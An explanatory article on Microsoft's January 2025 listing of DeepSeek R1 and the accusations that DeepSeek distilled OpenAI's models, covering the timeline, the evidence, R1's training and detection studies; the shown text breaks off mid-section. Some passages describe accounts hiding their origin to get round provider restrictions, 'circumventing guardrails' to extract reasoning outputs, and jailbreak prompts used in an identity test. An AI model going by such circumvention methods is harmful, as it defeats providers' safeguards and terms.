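# Microsoft's release of DeepSeek R1 on Azure during the investigation into DeepSeek's use of OpenAI's models

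## What did Microsoft and OpenAI do in the last week of January 2025?

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. On 28 January Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had improperly taken large amounts of output from OpenAI's models. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added R1 to the model catalogues on Azure, its cloud-computing platform, and GitHub, its code-hosting site. Some news outlets found the listing hard to reconcile with the investigation. Some also wrote as if the two companies had announced the investigation, which they had not.

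### The companies and the model

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. It released R1 on 20 January, as the Japanese outlet gihyo.jp (2025) reported, with open weights, which means that anyone may download the model's trained parameters and run them on their own machines. R1 is a reasoning model: it writes out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 was the model to beat in this class, and DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), put the two side by side. On AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 79.2%. (DeepSeek did not run o1 itself. It took the figure from OpenAI's reports, explaining that o1's API, the paid interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives its outputs, was hard to reach from mainland China.)

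R1 and o1 differed much more in price than in scores. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of R1's output, compared with $60 for o1, according to The Verge's *Inside Microsoft’s quick embrace of DeepSeek*.

Microsoft had a financial interest in both OpenAI's models and competing ones. It had invested about $14 billion in OpenAI, according to Benzinga's *Satya Nadella Once Bet Big On ChatGPT-Maker OpenAI*, and OpenAI's API ran exclusively on Azure. But Azure also earns money when customers run other companies' models, and its catalogue already held more than 1,800 models. The week before, Microsoft and OpenAI had renegotiated their partnership to let OpenAI rent computing power from other providers, as long as Microsoft had the right of first refusal.

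### Distillation

The accusation against DeepSeek concerns distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek's paper contains a clear example, with DeepSeek's own model as the teacher.

DeepSeek first assembled about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems. For each of these, a partly trained version of R1 wrote several solutions, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and DeepSeek reused some of them from the training of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The company then trained Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open-weights model with 32 billion parameters, to reproduce the answers when given the questions, with no further step after that.

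For comparison, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. In this kind of training, a model works by trial and error and gets a reward for each correct answer, with no teacher model to imitate. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the scores were 40.2% and 57.2%. On MATH-500, an easier mathematics test, both models scored above 90% and the gap was less than three points. The distilled model came within eight points of R1 on AIME with about a twentieth of R1's parameters.

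This helps explain why a company that has paid to build a strong model would want to control who trains on its outputs. The DeepSeek paper also calls distillation "both economical and effective", but says that progress past the current frontier may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Nothing in the Qwen experiment was improper, since DeepSeek owned the teacher, the student was openly available, and the paper invites other researchers to distil R1 in turn. DeepSeek is accused of unauthorised distillation, which would mean using the same method with OpenAI's closed models as the teacher, against terms of use that forbid customers to build competing models from the outputs. Microsoft was also advertising "distilled" R1 models for laptops that week, but R1 was the teacher for those models, so they have no bearing on the accusation.

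### 27 to 29 January, day by day

Microsoft began working on R1 before any investigation was public. People familiar with the deployment told The Verge that chief executive Satya Nadella and his senior leadership team had pushed engineers to test and deploy the model over about ten days, so the work would have begun close to R1's release.

On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and other companies tied to AI lost almost $1 trillion in combined value because investors feared that a cheap Chinese model could match American ones. By then DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's American App Store. Nadella was more optimistic. In a post a few hours before the market opened, he cited the Jevons paradox, a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it, and predicted that use of AI would "skyrocket" in the same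 way.

On Tuesday 28 January, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News it was "possible" that DeepSeek had stolen American intellectual property. He also claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but did not describe any of it. Later that day, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed suspicious API activity in the autumn of 2024. In its first response, OpenAI complained that companies in China and elsewhere were constantly trying to replicate American models. It named no company and did not directly address Bloomberg's report, as Kaur noted for Reuters in *Microsoft probes if DeepSeek-linked group improperly obtained OpenAI data, Bloomberg News reports*.

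On Wednesday 29 January, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to Report's summary of the article, *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025). investingLive (2025), which also summarised the Financial Times article, added that OpenAI would not give details of the evidence. OpenAI also issued a written statement, which Bloomberg had added to its story by 17:24 UTC.

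Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025) is time-stamped 20:00 UTC that day, noon on the American west coast. If the stamp is right, OpenAI's statement about DeepSeek had been public for at least two and a half hours when Microsoft put DeepSeek's model on sale. On Microsoft's quarterly earnings call shortly afterwards, Nadella told investors about the launch and said that DeepSeek had "some real innovations", a remark that CRN's *Microsoft Q2 2025 Earnings* reported.

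### What Microsoft offered

Microsoft mainly offered R1 as a hosted endpoint, running the model on its own servers. Customers who clicked "deploy" received an address and a key for sending requests to the model, in under a minute according to Microsoft. A filter for harmful content was on by default, but customers could switch it off. Microsoft wrote that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming", in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, along with automated assessments and security reviews. The announcement contains no results from any of these.

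GitHub (2025) offered R1 as a free public preview for developers who wanted to try it or compare it with other models. The service limited the number of requests and was not meant for finished products (heise online, *DeepSeek language model available in GitHub Models*).

Microsoft also adapted DeepSeek's models for Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows machines with a chip designed for running AI models locally. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop, so Microsoft used the small student models that DeepSeek had distilled from it. The first had 1.5 billion parameters, with versions of 7 and 14 billion to follow, according to Microsoft's *Running Distilled DeepSeek R1 models locally on Copilot+ PCs* (2025). It reached machines with Qualcomm's Snapdragon processors on 3 February. This smallest student was much weaker than R1, scoring 28.9% on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's own tests, against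 R1's 79.8%.

The Azure announcement does not mention OpenAI or an investigation. Microsoft edited the page on 26 March 2025, so the wording may differ from that of 29 January, although the sentences that Thurrott's *Microsoft Makes DeepSeek’s R1 Available Via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* quoted at the time are unchanged. The safety tests cannot establish whose outputs the model learned from, because red teaming and content filters deal with what a model produces. The listing is therefore not evidence that Microsoft had looked into the accusation and cleared DeepSeek.

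### Who confirmed the investigation?

Within a day or two, news outlets were reporting a simplified version of events. heise online's headline, *Microsoft launches investigation against DeepSeek*, presented the investigation as fact, although the article itself is more cautiously worded. TechSpot wrote that Microsoft "is currently investigating" the allegations. Foley (2025), in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, went further and wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI had together "claimed" on the day of the listing that DeepSeek may have copied ChatGPT's output.

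Bloomberg reported the joint investigation, citing people who asked not to be named because the matter was confidential. Microsoft made no public claim about it and declined to comment. Bloomberg's account is specific about who noticed what and when, and neither company denied it, but it is one news organisation's reporting from anonymous sources and does not carry the same weight as an official announcement. BBC's *OpenAI says Chinese rivals using its work for their AI apps* correctly attributed the report of the investigation to Bloomberg.

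Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) printed OpenAI's on-the-record statement in full. In it, OpenAI said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share more as it learned more. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI was responding to Sacks's remarks. OpenAI's comment to the Financial Times about "some evidence" was a little stronger, but neither comment presented a finding that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

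Bloomberg's sources described an inquiry into whether people linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's outputs in an unauthorised way, whereas OpenAI's statement is about whether DeepSeek used such outputs to train its models. Someone could extract a lot of text through an API without training on it. Neither the statement nor Bloomberg's description of the inquiry is specific to R1.

The closest thing to confirmation of Microsoft's part in the investigation is a remark OpenAI made to Euronews. Chadwick, in *OpenAI says Chinese companies are trying to use US models*, reported that OpenAI said it had investigated earlier attempts to distil its models and was working with Microsoft to identify and respond to those behind such attempts. OpenAI therefore publicly acknowledged that the two companies cooperated against distillation in general, but in the remark as Chadwick reports it, OpenAI did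 not say that they were jointly investigating DeepSeek.

### One company, two minds?

Thurrott found the listing "even more surprising" in light of the reported investigation. The available evidence suggests that Microsoft's leadership chose to release R1, rather than that the sales side promoted DeepSeek without coordinating with the security staff investigating it. The Verge's sources said the decision came from the very top of Microsoft, and Nadella later supported that account publicly. In a May 2025 interview with Bloomberg Businessweek, which Benzinga summarised, he recalled calling together Microsoft's senior AI executives after R1 appeared and telling his team to "Get it out". Microsoft was still interested in DeepSeek's models in June 2026, when it was considering a version of the newer DeepSeek V4 for its Copilot Cowork product, according to Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for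 Copilot Cowork* (2026).

There is no record of what Nadella knew about the autumn's API activity when he gave that order. He was aware of the general problem, because on a podcast in December 2024 he had called distillation "impossible to control" and joked that it was "kind of like piracy". But he was talking about the industry, and The Verge's account of his comments doesn't mention DeepSeek as a suspect. Microsoft had declined Bloomberg's request for comment before the listing appeared, so at least some people at the company knew the story was out when Microsoft went ahead with the release.

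The inquiry and the release also conflicted less in practice than the headlines implied. The inquiry Bloomberg described was about who had used OpenAI's API and how much they had taken from it. Microsoft could continue it while hosting a model whose weights had been free to download for nine days.

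## What have the accusers shown about DeepSeek's access to OpenAI's models?

OpenAI's case against DeepSeek rests largely on logs, account records and network data that indicate who queried a model and how much. OpenAI and others have described such evidence several times since January 2025, mostly in increasing detail. Their descriptions make it likely that DeepSeek employees used OpenAI's models in ways that OpenAI forbids. These descriptions are weaker evidence about R1, because most of the detail dates from 2026 and outsiders cannot inspect the logs.

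### The API activity of autumn 2024

The earliest evidence cited is API activity that Microsoft's security researchers reportedly noticed in the autumn of 2024. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said Microsoft told OpenAI about the activity, which might have broken OpenAI's terms of use or been an attempt by the group behind it to get round limits on how much data a customer can collect. Bloomberg did not report the volume of activity, the number of accounts or which OpenAI model the group queried.

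The Financial Times reported that the two companies had also blocked accounts they suspected of belonging to DeepSeek. If so, they acted before R1 had made DeepSeek a serious competitor, which makes it less likely that OpenAI made up the complaint to explain R1's success. But a provider can close an account on suspicion alone, so the blocking doesn't show how strong their evidence was.

The timing fits R1 but also other models. DeepSeek released V3, the model it built R1 on, in December 2024, and rumours that it had used distillation began then, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had released a preview of o1 that September. The group could therefore have been collecting answers from o1 or an older model, and DeepSeek could have used them for V3, R1, both or neither.

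OpenAI never gave details of the "some evidence" it cited in January 2025, and declined to when Fortune asked. Sacks's claim of "substantial evidence" adds little to OpenAI's, though it sounds stronger. As a White House adviser, he may have seen something that was not public, or he may have been repeating what OpenAI had told him, but OpenAI had the logs and responded to his remarks with more cautious wording.

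### What the House committee relied on

The US House Select Committee on China (2025) published the first official finding on 16 April 2025, in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to create its model. It also alleged that DeepSeek personnel had used aliases and a "sophisticated network of international banking channels" to access American chatbots, according to Taipei Times (2025).

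Much of the House committee's case came from OpenAI. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) reported that the committee cited testimony from the company, and the Taipei Times reported that OpenAI had supported the allegations in a written statement. The Israeli outlet CTech quoted the most important passage, which alleges that DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs".

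This allegation went much further than OpenAI's January claim that DeepSeek "may have" distilled its models. It was about DeepSeek's own employees and had no qualifier. It also concerned reasoning outputs, which are what a company would want for building a model like R1, so it bears more directly on R1 than the rest of the account evidence does.

It still leaves two gaps. The passage continues that such outputs "can be used" for distillation, which falls short of an allegation that DeepSeek used them to train R1. And it has no date. DeepSeek released R1 in January and the committee published in April, so employees could have extracted the outputs before R1 was finished, or in the three months afterwards. (The passage goes on to observations of R1 itself, which are model evidence and a separate matter.)

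The committee also goes further than some experts would in using the word "unlawful". Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described this kind of distillation as a breach of the companies' terms of service, "i.e. a contractual violation". Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She said that recreating a competitor's training data might count as improperly acquiring trade secrets, but she did not treat this as settled law.

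### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the same committee a memo, "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. Taipei Times (2026) carried Bloomberg's account of the memo, which contains the most specific description so far of what OpenAI had seen. An internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got round OpenAI's restrictions by using intermediaries that hid the source of their requests. OpenAI said employees had also written code to obtain outputs from American models automatically, and it pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers.

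An API exists to let people query a model with code, so writing such code is suspicious only in combination with the rest. The disguised route matters more because it suggests that the people involved knew OpenAI would have refused them.

OpenAI told the committee that distillation has legitimate uses but that it bars customers from using its outputs to build "imitation frontier AI models", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, discussed the memo in testimony to the committee that April. His *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026) says OpenAI reported that distillers were now going beyond copying answers and using its models to filter training data and to stand in for human feedback.

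The memo is mainly about models later than R1. Bloomberg described it as a warning that DeepSeek was using these methods to train "the next generation" of R1. Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo likewise described ongoing conduct. None of the passages that Bloomberg, Reuters, The Deep View or Mahmood quoted describes how DeepSeek trained R1.

Some readers nevertheless took the memo as confirmation of the older charge. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". A day later the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, published *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). It stated that OpenAI and Microsoft had both "claimed" in January 2025 that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT, though neither company had made so strong a claim.

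### Anthropic and the US government

Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its own accusation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total, MiniMax for more than 13 million, and Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million.

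Anthropic explained its attribution more fully than OpenAI had in January 2025. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic said it had traced these accounts to specific researchers at the company.

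The requests also looked designed to produce training data. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would give another model reasoning traces to learn from. Others asked Claude to grade answers against set criteria. A company can use those grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so they shape the new model even if it never copies Claude's sentences. Still others asked for inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions, and Anthropic inferred that DeepSeek wanted to train its models to steer away from censored topics.

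This is good evidence that people at DeepSeek have tried to distil an American model. But that model was Claude, and Anthropic did not date the DeepSeek campaign or name the DeepSeek model it was meant to improve.

In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned in a memo that distillation campaigns from China let foreign companies release models that only appear to match American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a second report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accused China of extracting capabilities from American developers through "industrial-scale fraud".

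On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA followed with a joint advisory, which the NSA announced on its website. The agencies named DeepSeek and five other companies (Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI). According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.

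"Late 2024" is the only detail here that covers the period before R1, and it matches the timing of the activity Microsoft reportedly saw. The totals cover six companies and four families of models, so they don't show how much, if anything, DeepSeek took from OpenAI in those months.

The agencies also wrote, in a passage that CyberScoop quoted, that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI strategy. In April, Toner had found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but she thought it unlikely that distillation was the main reason they keep up, and said that public information did not show how large its role was. The agencies may have had better information than she did.

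### The report about GPT-6 Astra

Nearly all of these accusations rest on evidence of access. The most recent one makes the strongest claim about training. On 28 October 2026, the technology news site The Information published *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*. According to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), the article reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had "relied heavily" on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. The DeepSeek model was V4.1-Flash 1017, an update released on 17 October.

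If the sources are right, DeepSeek has trained at least one model on OpenAI's outputs. However, the sources are anonymous, and that model came out 21 months after R1. OpenAI released Astra only in September 2026, so DeepSeek can't have used Astra's outputs to train R1.

### Replies from China

DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked them about the autumn 2024 activity. DeepSeek's published account of its training data is relevant to R1 but does not address who held accounts at OpenAI.

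The Chinese Embassy in Washington has denied the accusations in general terms and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights." TechRadar quoted the reply in a story about a US State Department cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax and asked American diplomats to raise distillation with foreign governments. The quoted reply did not address the accounts or the researchers whom Anthropic says it identified.

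A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which is not an official reply, argued that the United States had used the issue of distillation to align its agencies and legislators behind a common agenda. That could be true even if every accusation against DeepSeek were accurate.

### From access to training

Even if Microsoft's researchers were right that people at DeepSeek collected a large amount of OpenAI's output in late 2024, those people might have wanted it for something other than training. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes one such use, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on two tests of open-ended writing. AI companies also query competitors' models to compare scores.

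If OpenAI's description to the House committee is accurate, the evasion was more likely for training than for testing. DeepSeek had trouble reaching o1's API from mainland China, so an employee there might have needed a workaround to run an ordinary test. This would still break OpenAI's rules, but it would not be distillation. However, testing a model takes far fewer queries than building a training set, so it explains the volume poorly. It also doesn't explain why anyone would set out to extract reasoning outputs in particular.

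The number of outputs is a poor guide to how much they would have mattered, because a small collection of well-chosen reasoning traces might help a lot and a huge one might go unused. DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand worked examples, called cold-start data, before reinforcement learning, and later used about 800,000 examples. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would be far more than enough for the cold-start data but less than a fifth of the later set.

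Mahmood tried to get around this problem by looking at results. He noted that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and argued that independent innovation would be "highly unlikely" to produce such a steady gap, whereas distillation would do so naturally. But other forms of imitation would produce a steady gap too. Chinese companies can read American research, hire people who have worked at American laboratories, or steal secrets by other means. Toner considered factors besides distillation at least as important, and Mahmood conceded that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

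DeepSeek's reported conduct in 2026 makes it more believable that the company distilled OpenAI's models in 2024, because it suggests that DeepSeek was willing and able to break American companies' rules. It is not strong evidence, though, because DeepSeek's practices may have changed in between. Mahmood says that such campaigns have become more common and more sophisticated since R1. If so, DeepSeek may have done less in 2024 than its later conduct suggests.

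### How many independent sources are there?

The accusers are less independent of one another than they may appear. They include two of America's leading AI companies, the White House adviser David Sacks, a congressional committee and three federal agencies. The committee relied on OpenAI for its account of what DeepSeek employees did, and Sacks never said where his evidence came from.

Mahmood's testimony shows how one claim can come to look like several. He quoted the committee's "highly likely" finding and wrote that "independent reporting" had corroborated it. His footnote cites two articles from 29 January 2025, one in the Wall Street Journal about OpenAI's investigation and one in Fortune about Sacks's claim. Both appeared before the committee's report and, judging by their headlines, covered what OpenAI and Sacks were already alleging. The legal website Just Security similarly presented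 the autumn 2024 activity and Sacks's remark as background supporting the 2026 disclosures. It wrote that Microsoft's researchers "had observed" people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking data, but didn't mention that this claim depends on anonymous sources.

The accusers also have something to gain. DeepSeek's cheap models threaten companies that charge for access, and a finding that DeepSeek built R1 by copying would make American models look worth their price. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said its policy proposals would help American AI prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). Anthropic used its post about distillation to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

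These interests are a reason to want the logs, but they do not make the accusations false. OpenAI made its main claims to a congressional committee, and knowingly lying to a congressional investigation can be a crime. It also told the committee that distillation had continued despite its attempts to stop it, an awkward admission about its own defences. Microsoft, which reportedly raised the first alarm, stood to make money from DeepSeek's models as well as OpenAI's.

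Anthropic's evidence is the most clearly separate from OpenAI's, because Anthropic has its own platform and logs. Its description of DeepSeek's behaviour resembles OpenAI's, including the disguised access, the interest in reasoning and the use of a model as a grader. It is unlikely that both companies invented such similar conduct, though both could have exaggerated it, and Anthropic drew on information from other companies for some of its attributions. Their agreement supports the general charge that DeepSeek distils American models. The account evidence for the narrower charge, that DeepSeek had taken OpenAI's outputs by the time it finished R1, still comes almost entirely from OpenAI and Microsoft.

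## Does R1 itself show that it was trained on OpenAI's outputs?

R1's behaviour and its published training method do not show that DeepSeek deliberately trained it on OpenAI's outputs. Some text written by OpenAI's models very probably reached R1 through ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek acknowledges. The available tests can't reliably distinguish this indirect exposure from distillation, and DeepSeek has not published the details about its data that would help most.

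### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first described R1's training in January 2025. It gave more detail in a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which the journal Nature published on 17 September 2025. The revised version describes six steps. OpenAI's outputs could have entered at four of them (steps 1, 3, 5 and 6).

1. DeepSeek trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to predict text. The 14.8 trillion tokens came from web pages and e-books, and the model's knowledge stops in July 2024. Answers from ChatGPT that people had posted online could have entered here.
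2. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without showing it any worked examples. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and simple rules rewarded correct answers in the right format. The result was an intermediate model, R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.
3. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek prepared the cold-start data in a friendlier style. R1-Zero wrote the solutions, human annotators reworded some of them, and "an LLM" reworded more in the same manner. The context suggests that this was DeepSeek-V3, the version of the base model that answers questions, but DeepSeek does not name it. It could have been an OpenAI model.
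4. After fine-tuning the base model on the cold-start data (training it further on chosen examples), DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
5. DeepSeek returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on the 800,000 or so examples that it also used to distil Qwen. The model from step 4 wrote the reasoning solutions. Some of the other answers came from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, an older model of its own, DeepSeek-V2.5, had generated the non-reasoning answers in that data and human annotators had checked them. DeepSeek also added examples of program repair and web development without specifying who or what wrote the answers, so OpenAI's outputs could have entered there.
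6. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek-V3 made the judgements behind the helpfulness reward. DeepSeek does not specify who or what labelled the 106,000 examples behind the safety reward, so another company's model could have done it.

The scores after each training step suggest that any OpenAI answers DeepSeek put into the cold-start or fine-tuning data added little to R1's skill at mathematics. R1 finished less than two points above R1-Zero on AIME. The cold-start data lowered the score to 59.0%, and the later steps brought it back up. OpenAI's answers could have done more for R1's conversation, since R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers.

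This reasoning holds only if DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is true. The company published R1-Zero's weights, so outsiders can check how well the model performs, but its scores don't show whether DeepSeek trained it on worked examples before reinforcement learning.

### What o1's hidden reasoning rules out

OpenAI's o1 was the obvious model to imitate, but *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* pointed out that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning steps, whereas R1 shows its own. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that customers of OpenAI's API can get only a summary of o1's reasoning. DeepSeek therefore couldn't have collected o1's full reasoning traces through ordinary use of the API. It also couldn't have picked them up from the web pages in step 1, because o1 came out in September 2024, two months after the base model's knowledge cutoff.

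DeepSeek could still have trained on o1's final answers, or on the step-by-step answers of older models such as GPT-4o. Such answers are useful even without a reasoning trace. Rawat and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary answers from a Llama model, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 39.8% to 43.2%. With 1,000 answers from a reasoning model, traces included, it reached 51.0%. (The teachers differed in other ways too, so the traces may not explain the whole gap.)

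The House Select Committee alleged that DeepSeek employees had got round OpenAI's protections to extract reasoning outputs, so the fact that the traces were hidden doesn't rebut its allegation either.

### DeepSeek's defence

In the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages it used contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". The base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not intentionally included OpenAI-generated data in the "cooldown", the last phase of the base model's training. DeepSeek's researchers also told Nature's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

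One of these denials covers only the base model, and the other covers only reasoning examples. Neither covers the examples of program repair and web development in step 5 or the answers from V3's fine-tuning data, although DeepSeek separately attributed those answers to its own V2.5.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is a fair standard, but a paper can't easily prove that a company didn't use something. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed DeepSeek's paper, said he couldn't be 100% sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other labs' replication attempts showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them. His argument makes copying less necessary to explain R1's performance, though a company might still copy to save time.

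DeepSeek supported its defence with an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1 came out, so its training data couldn't have included o1's reasoning. After DeepSeek gave it about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024. The version that Alibaba had trained to answer questions scored 7.9%, and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's release, DeepSeek's version scored 18.1% and Alibaba's scored 4.6%, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the improvement.

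The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning even when the model has no o1 traces to copy, but not how DeepSeek made R1, which scored far higher than the experiment's model. Qwen2-Math was released before o1, but its training data could still include answers from GPT-4 and other older models.

Reinforcement learning also needs a good starting point. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, the model gets no reward and learns nothing from it, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the Nature article, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. DeepSeek had a similar problem in its early trials, when models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME. It succeeded only after moving to larger models.

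V3-Base answered correctly often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it, and Science News noted that this may be partly because it had trained on OpenAI models' answers published on the web. Nobody outside DeepSeek can measure how much those answers helped. R1 may therefore have benefited from OpenAI's models even if everything DeepSeek has said is true, but learning from public web pages is different from the unauthorised distillation that OpenAI alleges.

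### Why would a DeepSeek model call itself ChatGPT?

The best-known behavioural evidence concerns DeepSeek-V3. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT* reported that on 27 December 2024, AI researcher Lucas Beyer asked V3 eight times what model it was, and five of its answers were ChatGPT. A month later, TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* called this sort of answer "all the proof I need" in its headline.

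A model's claim to be ChatGPT is weak proof that its developer collected outputs from OpenAI. A language model has no built-in record of who made it, so it gives a name that fits its training text. By July 2024 the web held a great many ChatGPT conversations, and a model could pick up the name from them without its developer ever sending OpenAI a request. Neowin gave the similar example of Google's Gemini-Pro, which had claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin.

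Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such signs more systematically in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. In their identity test, they used "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get round a model's training, and asked each model questions such as which company had developed it. The strict score is the share of attempts in which the model claimed to be another known model. In a separate test, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content.

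| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o | Strict identity score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | not tested | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, instructed | 4.14 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instructed | 3.63 | 0.082 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, base | not tested | 0.211 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | not tested | 0.288 |

V3 and R1 misnamed themselves far more often than the other instruction-tuned models, Qwen and Llama. But Meta's Llama base model did so about as often as R1. Training a model to answer questions usually teaches it its own name, so a high rate of misnaming may only mean that DeepSeek put less effort into teaching its models their names than Alibaba or Meta did.

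The results for Microsoft's Phi-4 support that reading. Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet it mostly named Microsoft as its developer, apparently because Microsoft had curated the relevant training data. Some of the names the models gave may also have come from the jailbreak prompts. When the researchers counted only cases where the prompt contained no identity-related keywords, V3's score fell to 0.07 and R1's to 0.05.

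The similarity scores are also hard to read as a measure of which model learned from which, because R1 was rated more similar to o1-preview than the finished version of o1 was. On mathematics problems, R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to o1-preview, the highest of any model in that comparison, while o1 scored 4.50. V3's answers resembled GPT-4o's more than Llama's did, but slightly less than Qwen's did.

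The similarity test's weakness is clearer with models whose teacher is known. DeepSeek distilled a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from R1, and that model's answers scored 3.77 for similarity to R1 and 3.65 for similarity to o1-preview, which was not its direct teacher. Because the test barely separates the two, it can't establish that R1 learned from o1.

### A test that compares a model with its predecessor

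In July 2026 Rawat and colleagues published a more careful method, which looks at how a model has changed since an earlier version, called the reference. The researchers ask several possible teachers the same public questions, then measure how well the suspected student and the reference each predict the teachers' answers. Each teacher's score is ℓ(reference) − ℓ(student), where ℓ is the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. The most likely teacher is the one with the highest score, since the student improves most on the reference in predicting its answers.

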